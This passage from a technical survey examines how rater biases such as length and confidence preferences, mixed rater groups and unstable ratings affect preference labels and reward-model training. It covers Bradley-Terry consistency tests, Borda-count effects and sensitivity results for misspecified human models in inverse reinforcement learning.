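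Even if both conditions hold, the analyst learns only how length affects choices, not whether it should. If raters choose a padded answer because it looks thorough, length did cause the choice, but the analyst still can't separate the utility u from the hidden bias h. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs that differ in only one feature and asking raters for their reasons. The pairs are safer evidence, because people in Wu's experiment often justified choices they hadn't made.

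### Lawyers and longer documents

Overlap failed badly in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate) by asking for more or less depth, precision and nuance. Practising lawyers compared the versions and chose the better one 66.9% of the time. But the better version was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers might have recognised quality or just favoured length.

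The lawyers chose the better version 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in length and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest. A regression on these data found no significant evidence that a larger difference helped them choose the better version.

Yang and colleagues therefore kept each excellent version and had the model write a new weaker version that was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent version had 1,000 words and the old weaker one had 700, the new one would have about 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of their pairs again in this form, and the excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The regression had missed this effect, perhaps because the lawyers responded to which document was longer and not to how much longer it was.

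If being longer helps the excellent version as much as being shorter hurts it, its win rate at equal length would be 57.0%, the average of its win rates when longer and when shorter. Length would then account for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance, or about 66%. The plausible range for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues don't call this a bias, because good legal work often covers more exceptions and details, which takes more words. The new versions may also have contained more useful analysis than the ones they replaced. But the median comparison in the main study took less than two minutes, and Yang and colleagues accept that lawyers may have saved time with shortcuts such as picking the longer document. A further test could include weaker versions that the model rewrote without changing their length, to show how much the rewriting itself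 mattered.

### Confidence and factual errors

There is a stronger case for calling a preference a bias when the preference rests on a factual mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowd workers rated the answers' overall quality, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

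Excluding refusals to answer, the workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers thought the cautious answers had more. A rater may reasonably like a confident tone, but it doesn't make a claim true. The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers served as their own experts, and they acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased.

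Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. This is weaker evidence of bias, because confident answers may be better, or raters may see an answer they like as more confident. In another test, workers rated some answers that belonged to a different prompt. They marked more factual errors in these, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt, which suggests that general impressions affect specific judgements.

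An analyst therefore can't isolate the effect of tone by adding raters' own accuracy scores to the regression. Those scores already reflect part of tone's effect, so the coefficient on tone would be too small. Using independent fact checks instead would avoid this problem.

### For and against subtracting the effect

Scale AI attributes part of the Gemini models' unadjusted ranking to "a user bias for longer responses" and subtracts it to measure the models' underlying abilities. One argument for this is that developers can easily make a model write more, so without an adjustment it could rise in the ranking without knowing or reasoning any better. Developers also have a reason to adjust for length in training. Once a language model has learned to pad its answers, length no longer indicates quality, even if it did in the original comparisons.

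Li and colleagues are more cautious. They write that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and they accept that longer answers may have more substance. Their example is an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes it both longer and better. A single weight on length can also override reasonable differences between tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length is shorter for a summary than for creative writing.

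Part of the disagreement is about what the ranking is for. Someone who wants to know which chatbot people will enjoy using should keep the effect of style, while someone who wants to know which one gives correct answers has reason to remove it.

Experiments could settle some cases. To test confidence, researchers could show one randomly chosen group of raters a reliable fact check of both answers and give another group the answers alone. Suppose the confident answer contains an error and wins 70% of the time without the check but 40% with it. Then the raters without it relied on the answer's tone, or at least missed the error, and the 40% is a better guide to what raters want. If the answer still wins 70% of the time with the check, raters probably like the tone itself or care little about the error.

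To study the preference for length, researchers could repeat Xu and colleagues' test with people, comparing a short answer with a longer version that adds no information. Raters who prefer the longer version may have mistaken length for content, or the extra words may have made the answer easier to follow. Testing what readers of each version understood would help distinguish these explanations. If the preference disappears when raters have to read both versions in full, they were probably using length as a shortcut. If they still prefer the longer version after reading carefully and knowing that it adds nothing, there is little reason to call the preference a mistake.

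### Which data are enough

Analysts can tell from preference labels alone whether choices vary with length, formatting or tone, because the answers are in the data. They can measure the effect only if the feature varies among answers of similar quality, which they usually have to assume. Logs that record which raters wrote their own prompts and how those raters differ can help. Researchers can measure the effect without that assumption by designing pairs that differ in a single feature. To show that the effect is a bias, they need outside evidence of a mistake, such as a fact check that changes raters' choices. If raters know the facts and still prefer the longer or more confident answer, correcting their choices requires a normative assumption that this preference shouldn't count.

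## Do inconsistent choices reveal a bias, a mixed group of raters or no preference at all?

Some raters like long answers and others like short ones. Even if each rater chooses consistently, their pooled choices can contradict each other in ways that look like error or bias. These contradictions may come from how individual raters choose, or only from combining raters with different preferences.

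### A test that needs only bare labels

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time. If A beats C only 65% of the time in data with 100 labels per pair, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the model is almost certainly wrong.

The result rules out some explanations for why the model is wrong, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider family of models in which an option's win rate depends only on its advantage in utility and rises with it, though not necessarily along the Bradley–Terry curve. In all of these models, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C, which here means at least 70% of the time. A result of 75% could still fit a flatter curve, such as the one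 produced by raters who toss a coin on about half of all comparisons. But a result of 65% can't come from inattention that is the same for every pair, or from a constant advantage for one slot, averaged over both orders.

One remaining explanation is that raters pay less attention when they compare A with C. Another is that the order of the answers varied for some pairs but not for others. The raters may also have different preferences. If 100 raters never make a mistake, and 65 of them rank the options A, B, C, 25 rank them C, B, A, five rank them B, C, A and five rank them C, A, B, the win rates are exactly 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 65% for A over C.

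For larger datasets, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) gives a test that measures how far the win rates lie from the closest Bradley-Terry model. The test becomes more sensitive as the number of options grows, so a few comparisons per pair can be enough. But any such test needs comparisons that form loops. A dataset with one pair of replies per conversation has no loops unless the analyst assumes that replies to different prompts share the same features.

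### Consistent raters, inconsistent totals

Pooled choices can be inconsistent even when each rater is consistent. For example, three raters might rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The log-odds are 0.69 at each step and sum to 2.08 around the cycle, but the Bradley-Terry model requires a sum of zero. An analyst who fitted the model anyway would get equal utilities for all three options and might conclude that the raters have no preferences.

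Raters who disagree can still produce data that passes the test. If half the raters rank the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every win rate is 50%, which fits the model perfectly.

With rater IDs, an analyst can check each person's choices separately. But if raters sometimes make random errors, one circular set of choices means little. When judging each of three pairs once, a Bradley-Terry rater with win rates of 70%, 70% and 84% chooses in a circle 15% of the time, and a rater who tosses a coin does so 25% of the time.

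Repeating the same comparison is more informative. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair that splits raters 50/50. Everyone may be choosing at random, half the raters may always choose A and the other half B, or nobody may have a preference and the form may have forced them to pick one. Anonymous labels are the same in all three cases. Let *p* be a rater's own probability of choosing A, which varies from rater to rater. In this notation, their result is

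$$\text{disagreement between two raters}-\text{disagreement of a rater with themselves}=2\,\text{Var}(p).$$

Suppose two different raters choosing between A and B disagree 50% of the time, but a rater who judges the pair twice disagrees with their first choice only 32% of the time. Half the gap between these rates, 0.09, is the variance across raters in the probability of choosing A. This would fit a group in which half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half 20%. If raters remember and repeat their first choice instead of judging the pair afresh, the calculation overstates how much they differ.

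Repeating a comparison doesn't show whether a rater who wavers has a preference. To address this, Saravanan and colleagues add an option to abstain, which shows how many raters would choose neither answer. They assume that raters without a preference are equally likely to pick either answer when forced to choose. If those raters instead pick the first or the longer answer, forced choices also distort the split between real preferences. So far they have tested their methods only on simulated data. Abstentions are also ambiguous, because a rater may find the answers equally good, find them hard to compare or decline to judge them.

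Repeating comparisons and letting raters abstain can't show whether a preference reflects taste or bias, because a rater who always picks the more confident-sounding answer is as consistent as one who always picks the correct answer.

### Recovering groups from anonymous labels

Without rater IDs, an analyst can still try to infer the groups from the pattern of win rates. Suppose a share *w* of raters has utilities *a* and the rest have utilities *b*. With β = 1, the probability that *x* beats *y* is

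$$p_{xy}=\frac{w}{1+e^{-[a(x)-a(y)]}}+\frac{1-w}{1+e^{-[b(x)-b(y)]}}.$$

With four options there are six win rates but seven unknowns: three utility differences for each group, and *w*. With five options there are ten win rates and nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that with five or more options the solution is almost always unique, apart from swapping the group names. The exceptions include two groups with identical utilities, where any value of *w* fits.

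This was a long-standing open question, and earlier methods needed several comparisons from the same rater or choices among three options. But the result assumes that there are exactly two groups, that each follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and that every pair has unlimited labels. Most pairs in preference data get only a few labels.

Under weaker assumptions, anonymous pairs may not be enough to tell groups of raters apart. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that when hidden groups have systematically different preferences, pairwise choices can mix those preferences in ways that can't be separated without richer feedback. Rater IDs make separating them much easier. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a way to estimate each person's utilities from comparisons of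 only a few items, by assuming that a small number of hidden features explains everyone's tastes.

### What training does with hidden differences

Most developers fit one reward to everybody's labels and don't try to recover the groups. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this reward represents when choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context can be a rater's identity, their instructions or a bias.

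They proved that if raters compare randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they are ranked above. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who compare summaries. The last row below assumes that raters make no errors and split ties evenly:

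| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count, because two of the three groups prefer it to each alternative and the labels don't record how little they gain. If raters make Bradley-Terry errors, it still ranks first but wins only 50.3% of its comparisons. The error-free win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the additivity test would detect no violation.

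No method could recover average utility from these labels, because changing both 4s to 2s would leave every rater's choices the same but give the medium summary the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context can't always determine even the order of the options' average utilities. The order is right in some cases, for instance when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

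Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context, using a reward model that gives each answer a range of utilities instead of a single number. They tried it on HH-RLHF's separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two sets and hid which was which. The method therefore detected that something was missing, but it couldn't have identified what, because an answer can get a wide range if raters have different tastes, follow different instructions or find the answer hard to judge.

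### Why pairs can't show a decoy effect

The Borda count depends on which answers the developers include. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two groups of raters compare three responses. When the third response makes up 2% of the sample, the fitted reward ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

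A decoy, by contrast, does change raters' minds. Suppose X is a thorough but long answer, Y is a brief one, and raters are evenly split between them. Then raters are also shown D, which is as long as X but less thorough. D is clearly worse than X but not clearly worse than Y, and its presence can make X look better. If X now gets 60% of choices, Y 30% and D 10%, the odds of X over Y have risen from 1:1 to 2:1. A compromise effect is similar, but the added option is extreme and makes a middle option look like a sensible compromise.

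Both effects are differences between choices made with and without a third option. Pairwise data contain only choices made without one, so half of the evidence is missing however many labels there are. The Bradley-Terry model's extension to larger sets assumes that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Fang and colleagues call this assumption Luce's choice axiom, and it can't be tested on pairs alone.

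Choices from larger sets can reveal decoy effects if the same answers appear both with and without the decoy. But a change in the odds of choosing one answer over another isn't always a sign of bias. In a standard example, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. If a blue bus is added that is otherwise identical, the bus passengers may split equally between the two. The odds of driving over taking the red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although everyone is choosing sensibly. A rise in an answer's share when the decoy is added, such as from 50% to 60%, is better evidence of bias. If raters had fixed rankings, everyone who picked that answer from three options would also have picked it from two, so adding an option could never increase its share.

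Models of context-dependent choice let an option's appeal depend on what appears beside it. With pairs, the only context is the other option, so such a model can add a separate term for each pair:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=u(x)-u(y)+c(x,y).$$

Adding a term c(x, y) for each pair lets the model describe circular choices, which the usual model can't. Five options give ten win rates, and the usual model has only four free utilities to fit them. The added terms can account for the remaining differences, but they let the model fit any data, including the combined choices of the three raters who were each consistent but formed a circle together. Analysts can make the model testable by restricting these terms, but they still can't learn from pairs how adding a third option would change people's choices.

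### Ratings that change from one day to the next

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always have a preference to report. They looked for evidence in two datasets, both of which contain ratings rather than comparisons. In PRISM, people scored AI responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, raters scored the harmfulness of prompts rather than AI responses, and all of them were based in the United States (*PluriHarms*, 2026).

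In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion, and 14 as preferences that raters formed on the spot. The rest were four apparent mistakes in doing the task and one real but unsettled opinion.

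It is unclear how common such changes are. Ghafouri and colleagues found differences of at least 15 points in 20% of closely matched pairs of PRISM ratings in their main analysis, but in 55% in a later check with the same cut-offs.

PluriHarms measured inconsistency differently. It sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than those of the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much.

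They also simulated panels of five raters, which classed a prompt as harmful if most members scored it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did, so the 18.6% may include both sets. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flipped about 11%.

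These results show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the removed raters were unreliable. The measure doesn't use repeated prompts. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 counts as consistent, while one who carefully separates dangerous requests from requests for help may not. The stricter verdicts could therefore come from people who judge by topic.

### No preference or a weak one?

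The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost unrelated. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the PRISM cases the same way, and their greeting example is hard to explain as a stable opinion about the greeting. However, they classed cases partly by whether they themselves could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content were classed as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that an absent preference and a very unstable one can look identical.

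These raters may instead have weak preferences, or clear preferences but no fixed idea of what a score of 50 means. Someone who scores a polite greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over an insult every time. We therefore can't infer from the PRISM results how often raters would reverse a comparison.

Checking whether raters repeat their own choices is a poor way to tell a weak preference from none. A utility difference of 0.1 gives a win rate of 52.5%, and a rater who judges such a pair twice makes the same choice 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who chooses at random. An analyst would need about 640,000 repeated judgements to detect that difference. If all raters lean the same way, about 1,600 ordinary labels would be enough to detect the preference from the win rate.

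Whether raters choose at random or have a very weak preference often matters little for training a reward model. Either way, win rates are near 50% and the fitted rewards will be almost equal, as they should be. Raters who have no preference but rely on a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, are a more serious problem. Their choices can be perfectly consistent, so filtering out inconsistent raters would not remove them.

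### Which data are enough

If the comparisons form loops (A with B, B with C, and C with A), preference labels alone can show that choices don't fit a single Bradley-Terry utility function. They can't show whether the cause is a bias or a mixed group of raters. Anonymous labels can identify two groups of raters only under strict assumptions. Logged data with rater IDs can show whether cycles in the combined results come from individual raters or from pooling their choices. Repeated comparisons measure lasting differences between raters, and an option to abstain shows how many decline to choose, but neither distinguishes a stable bias from a stable taste. Detecting decoy and compromise effects requires choices from sets of three or more options, with the third option deliberately added or removed.

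## What happens when a bias is ignored or modelled wrongly?

Developers who can't identify a bias still have to train a reward model, so they either ignore the bias or guess at its form and size. Most of the evidence about the resulting errors comes from simulations, because researchers can only score an inferred reward against the true one, and nobody knows a real person's true rewards.

### Ignoring a bias

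Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their rewards from their actions. An unbiased planner values each situation s by the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')]$$

In words, a situation is worth whatever the best action a can be expected to bring. That is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next situation s′, averaged over the probabilities P of ending up there. Each bias changes one part of the equation:

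| Part of the equation | Bias | Effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Boltzmann errors | Better actions are likelier but not certain |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem even likelier than they are |
| Probabilities P | Optimism | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are |
| Reward r | Prospect bias | Losses can count for more than equal gains |
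| Adding present and future rewards | Extremal bias | The most intense moment counts, not the total |
| Discount factor γ | Myopia | Later rewards count for too little |

Chan and colleagues used 20 randomly generated environments and 64 candidate reward functions in their main tests. They measured error by log loss, −ln of the probability that the inference assigns to the true reward function. If all 64 candidates are equally likely beforehand, the log loss starts at ln 64, or 4.16. It falls to 0 as that probability approaches 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

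When the inference treated biased people as merely noisy (Boltzmann-rational with β = 10), the log loss could end up higher than it started, which is worse than learning nothing. In one example, a person on a grid looks only a few steps ahead, so they walk to a nearby reward without seeing a larger one further off. An analyst who doesn't allow for myopia concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger than the near one.

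The same thing can happen with comparisons. Take the answers X and Y from the earlier example, where Y is better by 0.2 but a bias adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing X. Suppose an analyst knows that the answers differ by 0.2 but not which is better, and X wins 57 of 100 comparisons:

| What the analyst assumes | Probability given to the truth | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before seeing any labels) | 50% | 0.69 |
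| There is no bias | 6% | 2.86 |
| The bias is 0.3 | 54% | 0.61 |
| The bias is 0.5 | 89% | 0.12 |

More labels make the mistake worse. If X wins 570 of 1,000 comparisons, the log loss rises to 28 for the analyst who assumes no bias.

The third row of the table is more encouraging. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias but the wrong size often led to much better inference than assuming only noise. Even the type didn't have to be exactly right. If a person discounted later rewards too steeply, it still helped to assume that they ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

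### How a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can reveal more about their rewards than rational people do, if the analyst knows the bias. Every bias except prospect bias improved inference, compared with rational behaviour, at one or more strengths. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

In their driving example, a driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping up speed. The analyst considers four weights that the driver might put on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight is, so the analyst learns almost nothing about it from watching. The analyst's log loss is 1.38, compared with 1.39 for a guess among four equally likely weights. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges between the cars if the weight is low,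 but goes off the road to overtake the front car if it is high. The log loss then falls to 0.69, the same as if the analyst had ruled out two of the four weights.

Good behaviour can reveal little about the goal behind it, because many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Random errors can add information, because their frequency shows how strong a preference is.

These results are about demonstrations, in which a person acts freely, and the analyst knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned. A comparison offers only two options, so a bias can show up in fewer ways. But a known bias can still help when a preference is lopsided. If x is better than y by 3, x wins 95% of the time, and an estimate of the difference from 1,000 labels has a margin of error of 0.29. If x always appears in a slot with a known disadvantage of 2, it wins 73% of the time and the margin shrinks to 0.14,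 because a change in utility moves the win rate more when the rate is closer to 50%. Any error in the assumed disadvantage would carry over in full to the estimate.

### Treating a bias as noise

Developers rarely know the form of a bias, but they can estimate β, which describes how consistently people choose. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether this is enough to infer people's rewards accurately. They gave simulated people several known reward functions to pursue, chose the β that best explained the resulting behaviour, and used it to infer unknown rewards. They then compared the regret from using this fitted β with the regret from using a default β of 1 and from using a correct model of the bias. Regret is how much worse one does by pursuing the inferred reward instead of the true one.

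Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. Modelling the bias correctly often did much better than fitting β. The reported results for biased people, including those from Chan and colleagues, are mainly about demonstrations.

The two sets of results are consistent, given how β affects the inference. A high β makes the inference treat every choice as strong evidence, so one mistake can count heavily against the true reward. For example, if someone picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 27% when β is 1, but only 0.7% when β is 5. Chan and colleagues assumed β = 10, which allows for few mistakes. A fitted β is lower for people who make many mistakes, so the inference is more cautious. For this reason, Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone unsure about β to underestimate it rather than overestimate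 it.

Setting β lower makes the analyst's inferences more cautious, which limits the harm from ignoring a bias but doesn't remove its cause. In the comparison of X and Y, an analyst who ignores the bias has a log loss of 2.86 after 100 labels with β set at 1, and 1.01 with β set at 0.2. Even the lower loss is worse than the 0.69 from before there were any labels, and it rises to 5.6 after 1,000 labels.

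Fitting β might not even produce this much caution. Suppose the analyst fits β to pairs with a known difference of 0.2, and the bias of 0.5 favours the better answer in half of them and the worse answer in the other half. The better answer wins 67% of the time in one half and 43% in the other, for an average of 54.7%. An unbiased rater with β = 1 would produce 55.0%. The fitted β is therefore 0.94, and the raters look almost unbiased. (An alternative is to adjust β from one comparison to the next.)

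Ghosal and colleagues examined why fitting β worked for some biases. For myopia, the best β was about the same whatever the person's rewards were, so a value fitted on known rewards carried over to unknown ones. For optimism, the best β varied with the rewards, and when the bias was strong, no reward function combined with random errors could explain the behaviour well. Under extreme myopia, the noise model fitted well, but about equally well for every reward function they tried, so the fit couldn't be used to identify the true one.

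The experiments also included seven real people, who pursued assigned rewards on a grid. Fitting β helped when people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The assigned rewards determined the correct answer to each comparison, so the result may not apply to raters who judge essays or advice.

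### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of human bias will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. It therefore matters whether the rewards inferred using a nearly correct model are also nearly correct.

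Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any set of observed actions, people's true behaviour could be almost the same as the model, yet the inferred reward would have a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

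In the proof, people depart from the model only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose people follow the model, except that those with one unusual reward are strongly drawn to pressing the pedal by an amount between 0.4999 and 0.5001. A press of 0.5 is then good evidence of that reward, but an analyst using the model would interpret it as an ordinary press. The average difference between the people and the model is tiny because the range is so narrow. Hong and colleagues think the data are unlikely to line up with the model's errors this way in practice.

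They also prove that the error stays under control if both the model and the real behaviour meet a condition called strong log-concavity. Their intuition for it is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{average difference between model and behaviour}.$$

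The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c is larger when behaviour points more sharply to one reward. Improving the model lowers the limit on the error, but the limit can be loose. For myopia, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a multiple of the error in γ. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true γ of 0.90 and an assumed γ of 0.95, the bound is 40, which rules out almost nothing.

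Their experiments were more reassuring than the bound. In simulations with myopia and other biases, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers adjusted their model from near-perfect play towards how people really played, its estimate of the pad's location steadily improved.

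Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in a model are harmless. They counted an error as harmless if the learned reward still ranks every policy in the correct order. By this standard, the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong β. If the learned reward only has to identify the best policies, the Boltzmann model also works for anyone who takes the best actions most often, however their mistakes are distributed. No error is harmless in a model that assumes perfectly rational behaviour. A wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about how the world responds to actions is harmful in all of the standard models.

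For a single comparison, the weaker requirement is that the better answer must win more than half the time. Inattention satisfies this requirement, but a bias towards long answers violates it whenever the bias outweighs the difference in quality.

The all-or-nothing standard in that paper could not measure how much harm a slightly wrong discount factor does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the harm can be large however small the error is. Its measure of distance between reward functions runs from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), and most unrelated pairs score about 0.5. If the discount factor is wrong at all, nobody can guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one.

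Their explanation uses a choice between a direct route and a detour. For example, suppose the detour pays 900 at once and costs 1,000 one step later. A person with γ = 0.9 values the later cost at 900, so the detour is worth nothing overall and the person takes it half the time. An analyst who knows about the 900 but assumes γ = 0.89 infers a later cost of 900/0.89, or about 1,011. An AI system that used this figure with the correct γ would value the detour at about −10 and almost never take it. With larger payments that nearly cancel, an even smaller error in γ would have the same effect.

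A wrong assumption about the effects of actions causes similar problems. Suppose stepping right on a slippery grid moves a person straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for all three moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so they predict the same behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, stepping right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

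These theorems describe the worst case. They also explain why Hong and colleagues' experiments went so well. The only unknown in those experiments was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the analyst could not make up for a wrong assumption by inferring large rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can avoid the problem if the true reward is among those that remain. They also criticise the way Hong and colleagues measure error, since two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, changing an action's reward from 0.01 to −0.01 is a small numerical change, but it makes the action worth avoiding instead of taking.

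Chatbot training usually treats each answer as one step, so neither the discount factor nor how the world responds enters the model. In that case, the fitted difference between two answers is wrong by exactly the size of the omitted bias, so a small bias causes a small error. The theorems matter more when raters compare clips of behaviour or long tasks and have to consider what happens next.

### Would ordinary checks notice?

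Wu's experiment suggests that asking raters about their choices would catch few errors, since its 50 participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Of the reasons people gave on swapped trials, 21% fitted the answer they had rejected and 35% fitted the one they had chosen, yet hardly anyone in either group objected. Most of the other reasons were too vague to match to either answer. The participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time.

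Another check is accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the reward model prefers the answer that the rater chose. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some of the training labels flipped at random, and tested them on unflipped labels. Flipping 16% of the training labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers for a small model (DeBERTa), and flipping 33% halved it for a larger one (Gemma-2-2B). But the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, and by 2.5 points with 20%.

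This contrast follows from how label flips change win rates. If an answer wins 95% of the time, flipping 16% of labels at random lowers its win rate to 80% and its log-odds from 2.94 to 1.41. The reward gap shrinks by about half, but the same answer still wins. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so it hardly changes until the gaps become too small to learn reliably.

The damage depended on which labels were flipped. Wu flipped 30% of labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the clearest preferences or the closest pairs. The small model reversed 23% of its preferences when the clear pairs were flipped, but 40% when the close pairs were. Flipping the close pairs also nearly eliminated the reward gap in both models. This is worrying because biases also do most of their damage in close pairs.

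Random labelling errors can also produce a bias. Wu's small model relied more on an answer's length as the labels became less informative. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with no flipped labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

Developers can mistake a damaged reward model for one that works if they look only at its own scores. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, picked the answer that a reward model trained with some labels flipped scored highest, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on unflipped labels. When half the labels had been flipped, the picks were no better than random ones. But the damaged model's scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four.

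Statistical tests could detect the damage even with 10% of labels flipped, but they compared the damaged models with models trained on the original labels. A developer whose raters all share a bias has no unbiased labels for training a comparison model.

Random flips are an imperfect substitute for such a bias because they don't favour either answer. If two answers are equally good, each still wins half the time after random flips, but the length bias of 0.85 from the earlier example makes the longer one win 70% of the time.

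Accuracy is also a less reliable guide when raters share a bias than when labels are flipped at random, because new labels from the same raters contain the bias too. For pairs like this one, a reward model that favours length predicts 70% of the new labels correctly, while one that has learned the true utilities predicts only 50%. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the biased one.

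## What further evidence can reveal a bias that choices hide?

When raters share a bias, more labels from the same people only repeat it, so revealing it requires other evidence. Swapped answers, feedback given once the consequences are known, and forced failures each help with one kind of bias. Tasks with known answers, response times and a second judge can in principle each help with many.

### Learning how a person plans

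*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But an observer who allows only for random errors can't rule out that the student overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

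Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's biases from behaviour instead of assuming particular ones. This meant learning what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, which turns a reward function into actions. Behaviour alone can't determine the planner, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Each of their two algorithms also makes a further assumption of its own.

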